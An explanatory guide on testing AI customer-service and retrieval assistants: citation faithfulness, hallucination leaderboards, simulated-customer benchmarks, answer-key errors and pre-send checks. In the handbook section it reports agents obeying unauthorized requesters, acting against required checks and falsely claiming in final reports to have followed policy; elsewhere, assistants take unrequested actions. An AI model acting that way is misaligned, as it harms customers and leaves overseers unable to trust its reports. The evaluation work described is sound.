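Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful only if the passage both supports the statement and helped cause the model to write it.

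One study tested Cohere's Command R+ model by copying a few words from its answer into another document and asking the question again. The model cited the altered document 57% of the time when it was a relevant one that the model hadn't cited before, and 12% of the time when it was a random one. The study had no comparison showing how often the model would have cited each document without the added words.

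Khan and Bhuyan added that comparison in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026). They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, five passages per question and required one citation per sentence. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still there.

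Across four sets of questions, the citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0%, 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% of cases. It never moved without the added words, so the words caused the change. When the answer already cited a passage for something else, the new answer cited that passage 100% of the time without the added words and 79% to 90% of the time with them. The high rate with the words is therefore not evidence that they attracted the citation.

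They also tested three versions of Qwen that other researchers had trained to search for information by rewarding correct final answers. None moved its citations significantly less often than the original, and one moved them slightly more often on one set of questions. The study would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points, so any benefit was probably smaller than that. A supplier's claim that its model has become more accurate is therefore weak evidence that its citations have improved.

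These tests show that a model can cite a passage because its words match the claim, but they don't prove that the model answered from memory. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered passage contained the words of the claim, so a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite it. They didn't check by hand how often that explanation applied.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied which parts of a model's internal activity make it add or drop a citation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the internal activity from one run into the other. Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the same name, here "Uganda", appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal representation of the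 answer, "Kampala", had less influence than they had expected.

Strengthening the identified parts restored more than 90% of missing citations, which is good evidence that those parts affect citing. But the experiment doesn't measure how often the model cites a passage it didn't use. The Llama and Qwen models tested are also small, and larger ones may behave differently.

A shop can test more directly whether an answer comes from the notice it cites. It changes the holiday deadline from January 31 to January 24 in a private copy of its policy documents and asks about the headphones again. If the assistant still answers January 31 and links to the edited notice, the date came from somewhere else, perhaps the model's training or an old copy of the page. The shop should also repeat the question with the original notice, because some answers vary even when nothing has changed.

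### Leaderboards and legal research tools

A supplier may point to its model's place on a public leaderboard such as FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind launched in December 2024. The benchmark gives models a document of up to about 20,000 words and a request to carry out using only that document. AI judges first reject responses that don't properly address the request, then check whether the document supports the remaining responses. The first step stops a model from scoring well with short, safe replies.

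The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard that ranks models by how often they add unsupported material to document summaries. In November 2025, the rate was 13.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 3.3% for the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more faithful. Those figures are a year old, so a deployer should look up the exact model it plans to use.

Both leaderboards give the model the right document. They don't test whether an assistant can find the holiday rule, notice that last year's page is out of date, or handle two pages that contradict each other. A poor score is a good reason to avoid a model, but the shop can't estimate its own error rate from a high score.

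Tests of commercial legal research tools come closer, because those tools have to search a large collection of rules and cases themselves. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues put just over 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4 without a legal database on 43%. A third product, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated at about the same rate as Lexis+ AI, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete.

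Those products have changed a great deal since then. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared three newer legal research tools and ChatGPT with practicing lawyers. The AI tools scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The test didn't include the Lexis or Westlaw products, and its overall score isn't a hallucination rate, so it can't show how much those products have improved.

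The most detailed recent test, *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), covers Chinese law and general AI agents, not commercial products. It tested 18 combinations of models and software on 3,414 legal tasks. Each combination made at least one error in 89% to 99% of its attempts. These rates are much higher than a user should expect on ordinary questions. The researchers kept multiple-choice and similar questions only if six other models had failed them on all four tries, and they counted an error anywhere in an agent's working, even if its final answer was right.

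The list of error types is more useful to a deployer than the error rates. Zhou and colleagues divide errors into 27 types, with "exception omission" separate from a misstated rule, a wrong deadline and an invented source. Each task has its own expert-reviewed checklist based on these types. A shop could use this approach to find out whether its assistant mostly invents rules or mostly omits conditions, since those errors need different fixes.

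The shop can find out whether it meets its 0.2% limit only by testing on its own questions, and the test needs to be large. If a random sample of n answers contains no critical errors, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. It would therefore need 1,500 answers with no critical errors. If it relies on a judge that misses 40% of those errors, it would need 2,500 answers with none flagged. A sample of 100 answers with no critical errors rules out only rates above about 3%, which is 15 times the limit.

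## Testing whether the assistant applies the rules in conversation

On January 10, a customer asks the shop to refund the $80 headphones she bought on November 20. The assistant replies that the holiday rule gives her until January 31 and that unopened electronics qualify for a refund, and refunds the $80. The rules support both statements, so the reply's faithfulness is 100%. But the assistant never asked whether she had opened the headphones. She had, so she should have received store credit.

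A scorer that compares the reply with the rules can't catch this, because the fact that decides the case appears in neither. The shop has to test whether the assistant finds out the facts it needs, picks the rule that applies to this customer and follows it.

### A simulated customer with hidden facts

Most tests of whether an assistant applies the rules in conversation use a second language model to play the customer. The best known is *τ-Bench*, which simulates an airline and a retailer. It comes from Sierra, a customer-service software company.

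To test the headphones case this way, the shop writes a private script for the simulated customer. She bought the headphones on November 20 and wants cash. She has opened them but will say so only if asked. The assistant gets the shop's rules and tools, which are programs it can call to look up an order, open a return, pay a refund or issue store credit. The two models exchange messages until the customer is finished. Afterward, software compares the shop's database with the result the shop worked out in advance, which here is one return, $80 in store credit and no cash refund.

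This way of grading lets the assistant word its replies however it likes, and it doesn't need a judge model. But it checks only the records. If the assistant issued the credit and wrongly added that it expires in a week, the database would still be correct. When the right response is a refusal, an assistant that changes nothing passes, even if it gave the customer the wrong reason. And an assistant that only answers questions changes no records, so its tester has to grade the replies against a list of required points.

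Attempts fail mainly because of mistakes in actions that change records. *SABER* (2025) analyzed three models on *τ-Bench* and found that each additional deviation in those actions cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% on the airline tasks and by 87% to 96% on the retail tasks. This is partly because the grading depends heavily on the final records, but these are also the mistakes that cost a deployer money.

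The simulated customer can make mistakes too, for example by inventing an account number. Shi and colleagues had two people with customer-service expertise read 194 conversations from their simulated bank, and only 4 contained a customer error serious enough to stop a good assistant from succeeding. The researchers admit that their simulated customers are simpler than real ones, who write ungrammatically and may not know the name of the product they are asking about.

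### Passing once and passing every time

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a single successful conversation is weak evidence. *τ-Bench* introduced a measure called pass^k, the probability that an assistant completes the same task correctly in all of k independent attempts. An assistant with a 90% chance of success on each attempt has a pass^4 of 0.9^4, or about 66%. If four customers with identical facts contact the shop, the chance that at least one of them gets the wrong result is about one in three.

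A tester doesn't know the true chance and has to estimate it. If the assistant succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate is:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 9 successes in 10 attempts, there are 210 sets of four attempts, and 126 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 60%. Raising the observed 90% to the fourth power would give 66%, but that shortcut overestimates reliability on average. The tester repeats the calculation for every task and averages the results.

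The gap between pass^1 and pass^4 also shows whether failures are spread across tasks or concentrated in a few. Suppose two assistants each succeed on 90% of attempts at 100 tasks. One has a 90% chance on every task, so its pass^4 is 66%. The other always completes 90 of the tasks and always fails the remaining ten, so its pass^4 is 90%. The second assistant is much easier to manage, because the shop can find the ten failing tasks and send customers with similar requests to a human.

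### The simulated bank

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi and colleagues, March 2026) tests assistants on 97 tasks in a simulated bank. The assistant has to search 698 documents for the rules during the conversation. It starts with 14 tools, and 51 more appear only in the documents, so an assistant that doesn't find the right procedure can't carry it out.

The best pass^1 was 25.5%. The best pass^4 was 13.4%, from an assistant that succeeded in 24.7% of single attempts. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, its pass^4 would have been below 0.4%, so it must have completed some tasks fairly reliably and almost never completed others. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) found the same pattern with Mistral Large, an open model that failed 84 of the 97 tasks on all four attempts.

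When Shi and colleagues supplied exactly the right documents, Claude-4.5-Opus's score rose from 24.7% to 39.7%, the highest of any model, while GPT-5.2's rose only from 25.5% to 32.7%. Most of the failures would therefore probably have happened even if the model had found every relevant rule.

A reader can't tell from the 39.7% whether the models misread the rules or understood them and then made a mistake on one of nine or ten actions. The researchers had language models explain the failures and then grouped the explanations. The largest group, about 23%, involved inefficient searching or unjustified assumptions, such as recommending credit cards to a customer who asked which account had the best referral bonus. In about 14.5%, the assistant mishandled products whose terms affect one another.

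Some assistants did the right things in the wrong order. The bank automatically rejects requests for a higher credit limit while a dispute is pending, but many assistants filed the dispute first because the customer had mentioned it first. Others believed the customer too readily. One customer claimed the bank had approved all of his disputes, and many assistants credited his account even though the system had just shown that one was still under review.

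Newer models do much better. In a May 2026 update, Shi and colleagues reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5, with a pass^4 of 20.6%. The model searched about half as often as GPT-5.2 but used more precise queries, and it searched again when the customer brought up something new. Some other models completed the task but then spoiled the result by taking an action the customer hadn't requested, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only wanted a replacement card.

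*τ³-Banking Benchmark*, the current leaderboard from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, ranks Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 (50.7%) and Muse Spark 1.3 (50.5%). The best score has roughly doubled since March and now exceeds what the earlier models achieved when they didn't have to search, but about half of the attempts still fail. A deployer can't assume that any recent model will come close to these scores. Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 24.8% in Tablan and colleagues' test, which used a simple word-matching search and a medium reasoning setting.

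### Long handbooks and required steps

Employees' assistants often work from much longer documents than a returns page. In *HANDBOOK.md* (July 2026), Panavas, Minus and colleagues gave AI agents 65 office tasks at ten fictional companies, each governed by a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. They changed the handbook's names, thresholds and procedures for every task so that a model couldn't succeed by remembering an earlier version.

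The grading also catches unwanted actions. In one task, a university's HR office wants exit interviews for three departing employees. The calendar starts with 283 events and must end with exactly 286. An agent that books all three interviews correctly but moves someone else's meeting fails. Of the 824 checks across all the tasks, 28% test for something the agent shouldn't have done.

The best of thirty model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of its attempts. A task has about 13 checks on average, and missing one means failure, so an agent that met each check 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 35% of such tasks. When the researchers allowed one missed check, the highest-scoring configurations' results roughly doubled.

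A single mistake may be tolerable if it is a wrongly worded subject line, but a termination that nobody authorized is a critical error. Agents made critical errors too. They obeyed requests from people who had no authority under the handbook to make them, and they carried out required checks and then acted against the results. In their final reports, they sometimes claimed to have followed the handbook when they hadn't, so a deployer can't use an assistant's own account of what it did as evidence.

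A check of the final records can also miss a skipped step that left no trace. If a lender's assistant approves a loan for a customer who qualifies, the record looks right even if the assistant skipped the risk assessment. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, January 2026) presents *JourneyBench*, which grades the steps. Its 703 conversations cover loans, telecommunications and online shopping, and each follows a path through a flowchart of required steps. A conversation scores zero if the assistant skips a step, adds one or takes them in the wrong order. Otherwise, the score is the share of details, such as account numbers, that the assistant entered correctly.

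The researchers also tested what happens when a tool fails or the customer can't supply a required detail. GPT-4o, working from a single set of instructions, scored 0.871 when neither problem occurred, 0.511 when a tool failed, and 0.309 when a detail was missing. The assistant should have stopped when either problem occurred, but it often carried on. Sometimes it entered an example value from a tool's description, so a customer with a credit score of 720 might be recorded as having 700.

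Balaji and colleagues then used a separate program to give the model one step at a time. GPT-4o's overall score rose from 0.564 to 0.717, and nearly all of the improvement came in conversations where something went wrong. They tested only models from 2024, and current ones would surely score higher. The comparison is still a good reason to also test with customers who don't have their order number ready.

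### How the customer behaves

The outcome of a request can also depend on who makes it. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested 20 models on 806 tasks in six fields, including customer service. For each task, several simulated customers had the same facts but differed in traits such as patience, trust or willingness to volunteer information, which the assistant had to discover from the conversation. A neutral customer served as the comparison.

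The researchers tried to isolate the effect of the customer's behavior. In customer service, they saved the assistant's first reply to each opening question and started every version of the conversation from it. Any later difference came from what the customer wrote next or from chance, which is still a problem because they ran each customer type only once per task.

The researchers found that success at the task varied with the type of customer, so an average can hide a group whom the assistant serves badly. If people who write little or get upset are more likely to receive the wrong refund decision, the deployer has a fairness problem as well as an accuracy problem. The researchers also scored whether the assistant met needs the customer had expressed, such as a plainer explanation, and a model that was good at the task wasn't necessarily good at this.

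Customer service scores varied widely between models. Gemini 3.8 scored highest of the 20 for completing tasks in line with policy, with 94.15 out of 100, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.74 and GPT-6 Astra 82.71. MiniMax M3 scored lowest, at 22.66, although it had the highest score in health consultation. Strong results in another field are therefore not a good reason to choose a model for a returns desk.

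### When the answer key is wrong

All of these scores depend on the expected result being right, which it often isn't. On Princeton University's agent leaderboard, the page for *τ-bench (airline, original)* carries a warning that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, including incorrect answers and answers that contradict the airline's policy. The leaderboard's main results now use *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which contains only the other 26.

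*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026), an audit published in August, used language models to rate how well the expected behavior in each τ³-Bench airline task complied with the policy. τ³-Bench is a later version in which Sierra incorporated corrections from users. Ratings ran from 1 to 10, with 4 to 6 meant to indicate clear violations. The average was 5.28 with Claude-4.5-Sonnet as the judge and 3.80 with GPT-5.4.

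Most of the expected answers record only the final outcome, such as whether to approve a cancellation, and the judges took off points for every required step that an answer left out. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that a short answer can therefore get a low score even when it is correct. The audit gives average ratings, not the share of tasks with a wrong answer, so it doesn't show that half of the expected answers break the airline's rules. It also didn't recalculate any assistant's score. When a person rated 50 computer-generated tasks on this measure and two others, agreement with the judges ranged from moderate to strong and was strongest on how many policy rules a task challenged.

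The audit found errors in the expected answers for tasks that language models had written. Some answers included steps that don't exist in the policy, and others omitted a confirmation that the policy requires. One required the assistant to offer travel insurance after booking, which the policy forbids, so an assistant that followed the policy would have failed that task. A deployer that asks a language model to write its test cases should expect errors like these.

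Other audits have measured how much such errors change the scores. Removing the seven airline tasks that Cao found ambiguous raised GPT-5's score from 60.0% to 64.5% but changed two other models' scores by less than one point, so the errors had understated GPT-5's lead. On one task, three models failed all 12 attempts. The policy mentions compensation "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling" a delayed flight. The models refused compensation to a customer who hadn't changed or canceled anything, but the answer key required it.

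The effect can be far larger when the fault is in the scoring program. Xiao and Cai examined a test in which models calculate the tax that someone owes. The scoring program deleted decimal points before reading the answer, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. It also rejected every answer when the correct amount was zero. With both faults fixed, three models that had passed 8 or 9 of the 96 cases passed between 87 and 91 with the same answers.

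Errors in a test can also raise scores. In a scheduling test, the instructions allowed at most one hour between appointments, but the scoring program accepted gaps of up to 24 hours. Small differences between models on a leaderboard therefore mean little until someone has checked the answers, and a deployer should be equally suspicious of its own test.

### Building a test from the deployer's own rules

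A public benchmark can help a shop choose a model, but only a test based on the shop's own rules can show whether the assistant applies the holiday deadline. The table gives some examples. The test sets the date to January 10, and all goods are unopened unless otherwise noted.

| What the test covers | The simulated customer | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the holiday period | One customer bought headphones on October 31, another on November 1 | Refuse the first and open a return for the second |
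| End of the holiday period | One customer bought headphones on December 25, another on December 24 | Refuse the first, whose 14 days ended on January 8, and open a return for the second |
| An exception | Has opened the headphones but says so only if asked | Open a return for store credit, with no cash refund |
| An ineligible request | Wants a refund for a laptop bought on October 1 | Refuse and leave the records unchanged |
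| A persistent customer | Wants the same refund, asks four times and then claims that a clerk promised it | Pay nothing and hand the claim to a human |
| A question the policy doesn't answer | Wants to exchange the headphones for another color | Explain that the policy doesn't cover exchanges, and hand off |

The dates come in pairs because an assistant that refused everyone would pass every test where refusal is correct. Each ineligible customer should therefore have an eligible counterpart who differs in only one fact.

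Testers need to script the persistent customer carefully. Asking four times doesn't change what the rules allow, so the fourth answer should match the first. But if the customer says a clerk made a promise, the assistant shouldn't accept the claim, as the bank's assistants did with the disputes, or dismiss it, because the promise might bind the shop through apparent authority.

Koren and colleagues look for gaps in a test set by counting the share of policy rules that at least three tasks challenge, meaning that the customer asks for something the rule forbids. For the τ³-Bench airline tasks, the share was only 31% or 46%, depending on the judge, so a high score there is little evidence that an assistant applies most of the airline's rules correctly. The shop has four rules, so three challenges to each, plus an eligible counterpart for every challenge, make 24 scenarios. Running each scenario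 four times with each of three customers (neutral, terse and angry) takes 288 conversations, which software can run overnight.

Before the shop runs any of the tests, two people should separately work out the correct results using the written standard. Even careful authors make mistakes. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests how assistants handle emotional customers, reviewed all 580 of its tasks by hand and had to correct 101. The shop should also test the scoring program on a few conversations written by staff, including some that are deliberately wrong. For example, a conversation that ends with the right store credit but also a cash refund has to fail.

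If the assistant fails a scenario on every attempt, the shop should recheck the expected result before blaming the assistant. For *τ-Emotion-Bench*, a person using the same tools attempted some of the tasks that every model had failed, and completed them. If someone on the shop's staff can't complete a scenario with the assistant's documents and tools, the fault is in the scenario, the documents or the tools.

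The overall failure rate in such a test will be much higher than the one customers experience, because the shop has filled the test with difficult cases. To estimate the real rate, the shop has to weight each kind of case by how often it occurs. Suppose the assistant gets 20% of holiday returns wrong and 0.5% of everything else. If holiday returns make up 10% of January's conversations, about 2.5% of customers that month will get a wrong result. In June, when nobody asks about the holiday rule, the rate will be 0.5%, and the assistant will seem to have improved even though it hasn't changed.

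## Checking and limiting answers before they are sent

If testing shows that the assistant makes too many errors, the shop can add a safeguard between the model's draft and the customer without waiting for a better model. The safeguard can be a firmer instruction, a second model, a program or a person. Stricter safeguards usually stop more errors, but they also hold back more good answers.

### Instructions and quotations

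The mildest measure is to instruct the assistant to answer only from the retrieved passages and to tell the customer if those passages don't cover the question. This should discourage invented rules such as the postage fee, and it adds no noticeable delay.

How well an instruction to decline works depends on the model. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a test in which three OpenAI models got 100 questions without any documents to answer from. Without an instruction to decline, they answered every question. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined all 100, but the older GPT-3.5-turbo declined only 62. When a separate program blocked answers that lacked evidence, the figure was between 98 and 100 for all three. Because declining was always correct, the test can't show how many good answers the program would have blocked.

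LinkedIn's support assistant had a better result in a more realistic setting. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) reports simulations that replayed old support conversations. With ordinary retrieval, 4.8% to 6.2% of responses contained a claim that the retrieved articles didn't support. The full system, which must answer from those articles instead of the model's memory, reduced that share to below 0.1%. The researchers credit that constraint, though the full system may have differed in other ways. Its completeness score was lower, at 87.8%.

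The shop can also show the rule itself under the answer. It has already stored the exact words of each rule, so a program can copy "Opened electronics earn store credit only" under any reply about returning headphones. The model doesn't generate the quotation, so it can't introduce errors into it. A customer wrongly told that she will get a full refund could then notice the condition, although it's unclear how many customers would.

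A program can also compare the figures. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), which describes the approach of the software company FlowX, proposes matching each value in an answer against the source, checking the arithmetic and declining to answer if the match is too weak. This would stop an answer that wrongly gives the deadline as January 30, but not one that gives the correct date to a customer it doesn't apply to, such as someone who bought headphones on October 31.

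### A second model that checks each claim

The programs that score an assistant's claims in testing can also check its draft answers before they are sent. The checker compares each claim with the retrieved passages, and the software blocks or rewrites any draft that contains an unsupported claim. This catches invented rules and misread passages. MiniCheck and Vectara's HHEM are small models built for this job, and a deployer can also use a large general model.

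The check has to finish while the customer is waiting. According to *Grounding Probes* (2026), small classifiers mark unsupported passages within tens of milliseconds. Methods that generate several answers and check whether they disagree use five to ten times as much computation as generating one answer, and add seconds to the wait.

Small checkers are useful but still make many errors. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports that the HalluGuard model caught 77.7% of unsupported claims and passed 90.7% of supported ones. Chaganti ran HHEM and an entailment model on the same 9,226 claims, and the two checkers agreed on only 74.9% of them.

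A deployer could send only the doubtful claims to a large model. Do Rosario and Atef tested this on 495 claims in an experiment described in *GauntletScore* (2026). It changed the cost more than the accuracy, because the small and large models were about equally accurate. But the models made different errors, so requiring both to approve a claim might catch more misstatements and also raise more false alarms.

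### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a checker catches 80% of wrong answers but also blocks 5% of correct ones. The shop's assistant writes 1,000 answers, of which 30 are wrong.

| | Wrong answers | Sound answers |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 24 | 49 |
| Sent | 6 | 921 |

The error rate among the answers customers receive falls from 3% to about 0.65%. If all the errors are critical, that is still about three times the shop's limit of 0.2%. Two thirds of the blocked answers were correct.

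If staff handle the 73 blocked answers at $5 each, the shop pays $365 to stop 24 errors, or about $15 per error. On the shop's earlier assumptions, one customer in ten relies on an error and loses $50, so an error costs $5 on average and the checker costs more than it saves. If that loss were $500, an error would cost $50 on average and the checker would save money. For questions about life insurance or medical leave, the shop should accept many more false alarms.

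The checker is less worthwhile when the assistant makes few errors. If only 5 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the same checker stops 4 of them and blocks about 50 correct ones, so each error it stops costs around $68. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests programs for verifying bibliographic citations, reaches a similar conclusion. Checking with a language model is worthwhile mainly where errors are common or where a person reviews the flagged answers.

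A deployer also has to ask whether a supplier's figures are per claim or per answer. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of sound claims and a typical answer contains four claims, it will block about 19% of sound answers, assuming its mistakes are independent. In this example, it would block roughly 180 sound answers instead of 49. At HalluGuard's rate, it would block nearly a third.

The shop can reduce the number of handoffs by having the model rewrite a blocked draft and handing off only if the second draft also fails. But each extra attempt increases the chance that a wrong answer will pass the check, so the shop should limit the number of rewrites.

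The checker can also delete just the rejected sentence. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) found that most faulty answers contained a single unsupported claim, which suggests that the rest is often worth keeping. But when Chaganti's research assistant dropped unsupported claims, faithfulness rose from 0.44 to 0.69 while the share of the correct papers it cited fell from 38.5% to 26.7%. Deleting "if you have opened them, you will get store credit" from a correct reply about headphones would turn the reply into a misstatement.

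### Declining and handing off

When support for an answer is weak, the assistant can say that it can't confirm the rule and hand the question to a person. This stops it from filling gaps in the policy.

Products differ widely in how often they answer when a search has found little of use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared three retrieval products, including in 54 trials of this kind. Google's Gemini answered in 53 of them, OpenAI's product in 12 and CustomGPT.ai's in 9. Deployers can't decide whether to send an answer just by checking that it cites a source, because 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited one. A cautious product may also decline questions it could have answered. In 11% of the cases where CustomGPT.ai declined, it had cited evidence it might have used.

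Models are poor at deciding when not to answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on whether they declined when the supplied text was flawed. On tasks with several documents, even the leading models were right less than half the time. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning helped in that study, but models could learn the skill through training. Newer models may well do better.

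Human assessors reviewed 2,265 answers from a Korean financial assistant in service, and *K-FinHallu* (2026) estimates from a closer look at some of them that 21.9% contained hallucinations. Experts confirmed 224 hallucinations, including 65 "false acceptances", where the assistant answered when it should have declined, and 11 false refusals. A stricter threshold for answering seems a good idea for an assistant like this one, as long as someone responds to the questions it hands off.

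### Eligibility code and approved answers

Models often make mistakes when counting days or combining rules, but ordinary code does both reliably. For the headphones, a program looks up the order and finds the purchase date and the type of goods. If the date falls between November 1 and December 24, it sets the deadline to January 31. Otherwise it adds 14 days for electronics and 30 for anything else. It does not return "refund" or "store credit" until it has an entry for whether the customer has opened the box. The model only collects the missing fact and explains the result.

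Having a program check each answer against the shop's rules before it is sent stops wrong dates, wrong amounts and correct rules applied to the wrong case. The check takes almost no time. *VERITYGATE* (2026) reports that a program checked 14 claims against structured records in about nine millionths of a second. The main drawback is upkeep, because the shop now has each rule in two places. If the promotions manager extends the holiday deadline on the website and nobody updates the program, the assistant will turn away customers who qualify.

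Code is less useful for checking rules about the conversation itself. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, counted how many requirements in the policies of three simulated businesses a program could check from an assistant's proposed action alone. The count was 14 of 43 for an airline, 1 of 50 for a phone company and none of 28 for a retailer. The retailer's requests contain little more than an order number, so the program has to look up the order. That is easy, but working out whether a customer has clearly agreed to a cancellation is harder.

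A badly fitted checking program can also block legitimate requests. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, which checks an assistant's actions with code, on airline tasks. The assistant's success rate rose from 86.5% to 96.9% on tasks where it should refuse, but fell from 43.3% to 21.2% on tasks where it should make a change.

For payments, a hard limit is still worth having. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a gateway that rejects any action the deployer hasn't written a permission for. *Prove It, Part 2*, an AWS article (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), gives a cap on refunds as an example. The cap holds however long a customer argues with the assistant, because the assistant doesn't control it.

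For a few high-stakes questions, the deployer can write the whole answer in advance. An employer might approve the sentence "You can keep your life insurance only if you apply within 31 days of leaving" and let the assistant select it but not reword it. The assistant then can't invent a rule or drop the deadline, although it can still pick the wrong answer. Someone has to review the approved answers whenever the rules change.

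Approved text is also a sensible fallback when a check leaves nothing to send. In the *VERITYGATE* tests, 24.7% of GPT-4o-mini's explanations had no verified claims, compared with 1.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Translating the policy into logic

AWS also sells one of the strictest checks on what an assistant writes, called Automated Reasoning checks. An, Bayless and colleagues explain how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

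The deployer uploads a policy document, and software splits it into passages. A language model turns each passage into variables and rules. The shop might get variables for the purchase date, whether the goods are electronics and whether the customer has opened them, along with a rule that opened electronics don't qualify for a cash refund. The software merges variables that mean the same thing and looks for contradictory rules. A person can then read the rules in structured English, try them on sample questions and correct them. AWS has since added links from each rule to the passage it came from (*Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026)).

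When the assistant drafts an answer, several language models separately translate the question and answer into those variables. If the translations differ, the check labels the answer ambiguous. If they match, a solver (a program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements) compares them with the rules.

Suppose the draft says that the customer will get a full refund for the headphones she bought on November 20. The solver finds that this is true if the box is unopened and false if it is open, so it reports that the answer is possible but doesn't follow from the rules, and gives an example of each case. This check can therefore catch a missing condition, which a faithfulness score can't.

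The solver can also combine rules that models overlook. In An and colleagues' example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to enter a park in low season, and a chatbot answers no. Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the answer, but the solver found that the visitor could buy $15 of park credit for $9 and get in for about $35.34.

#### What the 99% covers

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced the product with a figure that is easy to misread. An and colleagues measured what they call soundness:

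soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

In testing, the check made 1,689 decisions about answers to policy questions. It approved 179 answers, of which 10 were wrong, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. A check that rejected every answer would score 100% on this measure. This one approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

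AWS's descriptions don't always match this. In its notice about source links, AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", which sounds like the measure that came out at 14.9%. Buliani and colleagues write that more than 99% of the answers marked valid were correct, but An and colleagues put that at 94.4%. However, the lower figure comes from a test in which a third of the answers were faulty. At the shop's 3% error rate, about 99.6% of the answers approved by the same check would be correct.

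An and colleagues ran other checkers on the same test. The last two columns below apply their results to the shop's 1,000 answers. SelfCheckGPT is one of the methods that look for disagreement among several answers.

| Check | Faulty answers caught | Sound answers blocked | Wrong answers sent, of 30 | Sound answers blocked, of 970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 65% | 16% | 10 | 152 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 79% | 14% | 6 | 133 |
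| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | 91% | 45% | 3 | 437 |
| Three language-model judges, all of which must approve | 95% | 68% | 2 | 656 |
| Automated Reasoning checks | 98% | 85% | About 1 | 825 |

Most of the researchers work for AWS. They also created the faulty answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition or changing a yes to a no, so real errors may be easier or harder to catch. The pattern is still plausible. Nearly all the sound answers would have to be rewritten or referred to a person, which might be acceptable for a bank's mortgage questions but would make no sense for questions about opening hours.

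Using policies from six businesses, An and colleagues gave the solver's feedback to a language model and let it revise its answers. The share that passed rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. Buliani and colleagues compare $13.60 for checking 100,000 answers by machine with $80,000 for having people review them all. If 54% of those answers never passed, as in An and colleagues' test, having people review only those would still cost $43,200.

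Each Automated Reasoning check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks work only in US English and return a result without blocking anything, so the deployer's own software has to block the answer.

#### Where translation fails

The solver's logic is reliable, but it applies whatever rules the language model wrote down. Ryanair's refund policy first rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and lists exceptions later. In An and colleagues' case study, the translation missed an exception for passengers whom the airline had denied boarding, so the check rejected a correct answer. After people spent several hours correcting the rules, the share of correct answers that passed rose from 25% to 45.5% in a test of 62 answers, and wrong approvals fell from two to none.

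*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) shows that a solver can give the same verdict for a translation with a reversed inequality as for the correct one. If the shop's rule were translated as "refund after at least 30 days" instead of "within 30 days", the logic would still be consistent. Translating each answer three times wouldn't help, because all three translations would be checked against the same wrong rule. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of the field, calls checking that a translation has kept the meaning an open challenge, so for now the owner of each rule has to read the translated version.

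The check also misses anything the variables don't capture. AWS gives the example of a student who claims an extension with a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the claim may pass.

### Guiding the whole conversation

Checks on a final answer or action can come too late. A phone company's assistant may have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer to change a setting and then confirm that the phone works. If it skips the diagnosis, a checking program may have no forbidden action to block.

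PolicyGuide, built by Kang and colleagues, turns the policy into a flowchart of required steps. Before the assistant replies to each message, a second model identifies how far the customer's request has progressed and gives the assistant the next step. Ordinary code stores the current place in the flowchart between messages. If the assistant tries to change a record too early, the software blocks the change and sends the assistant new guidance.

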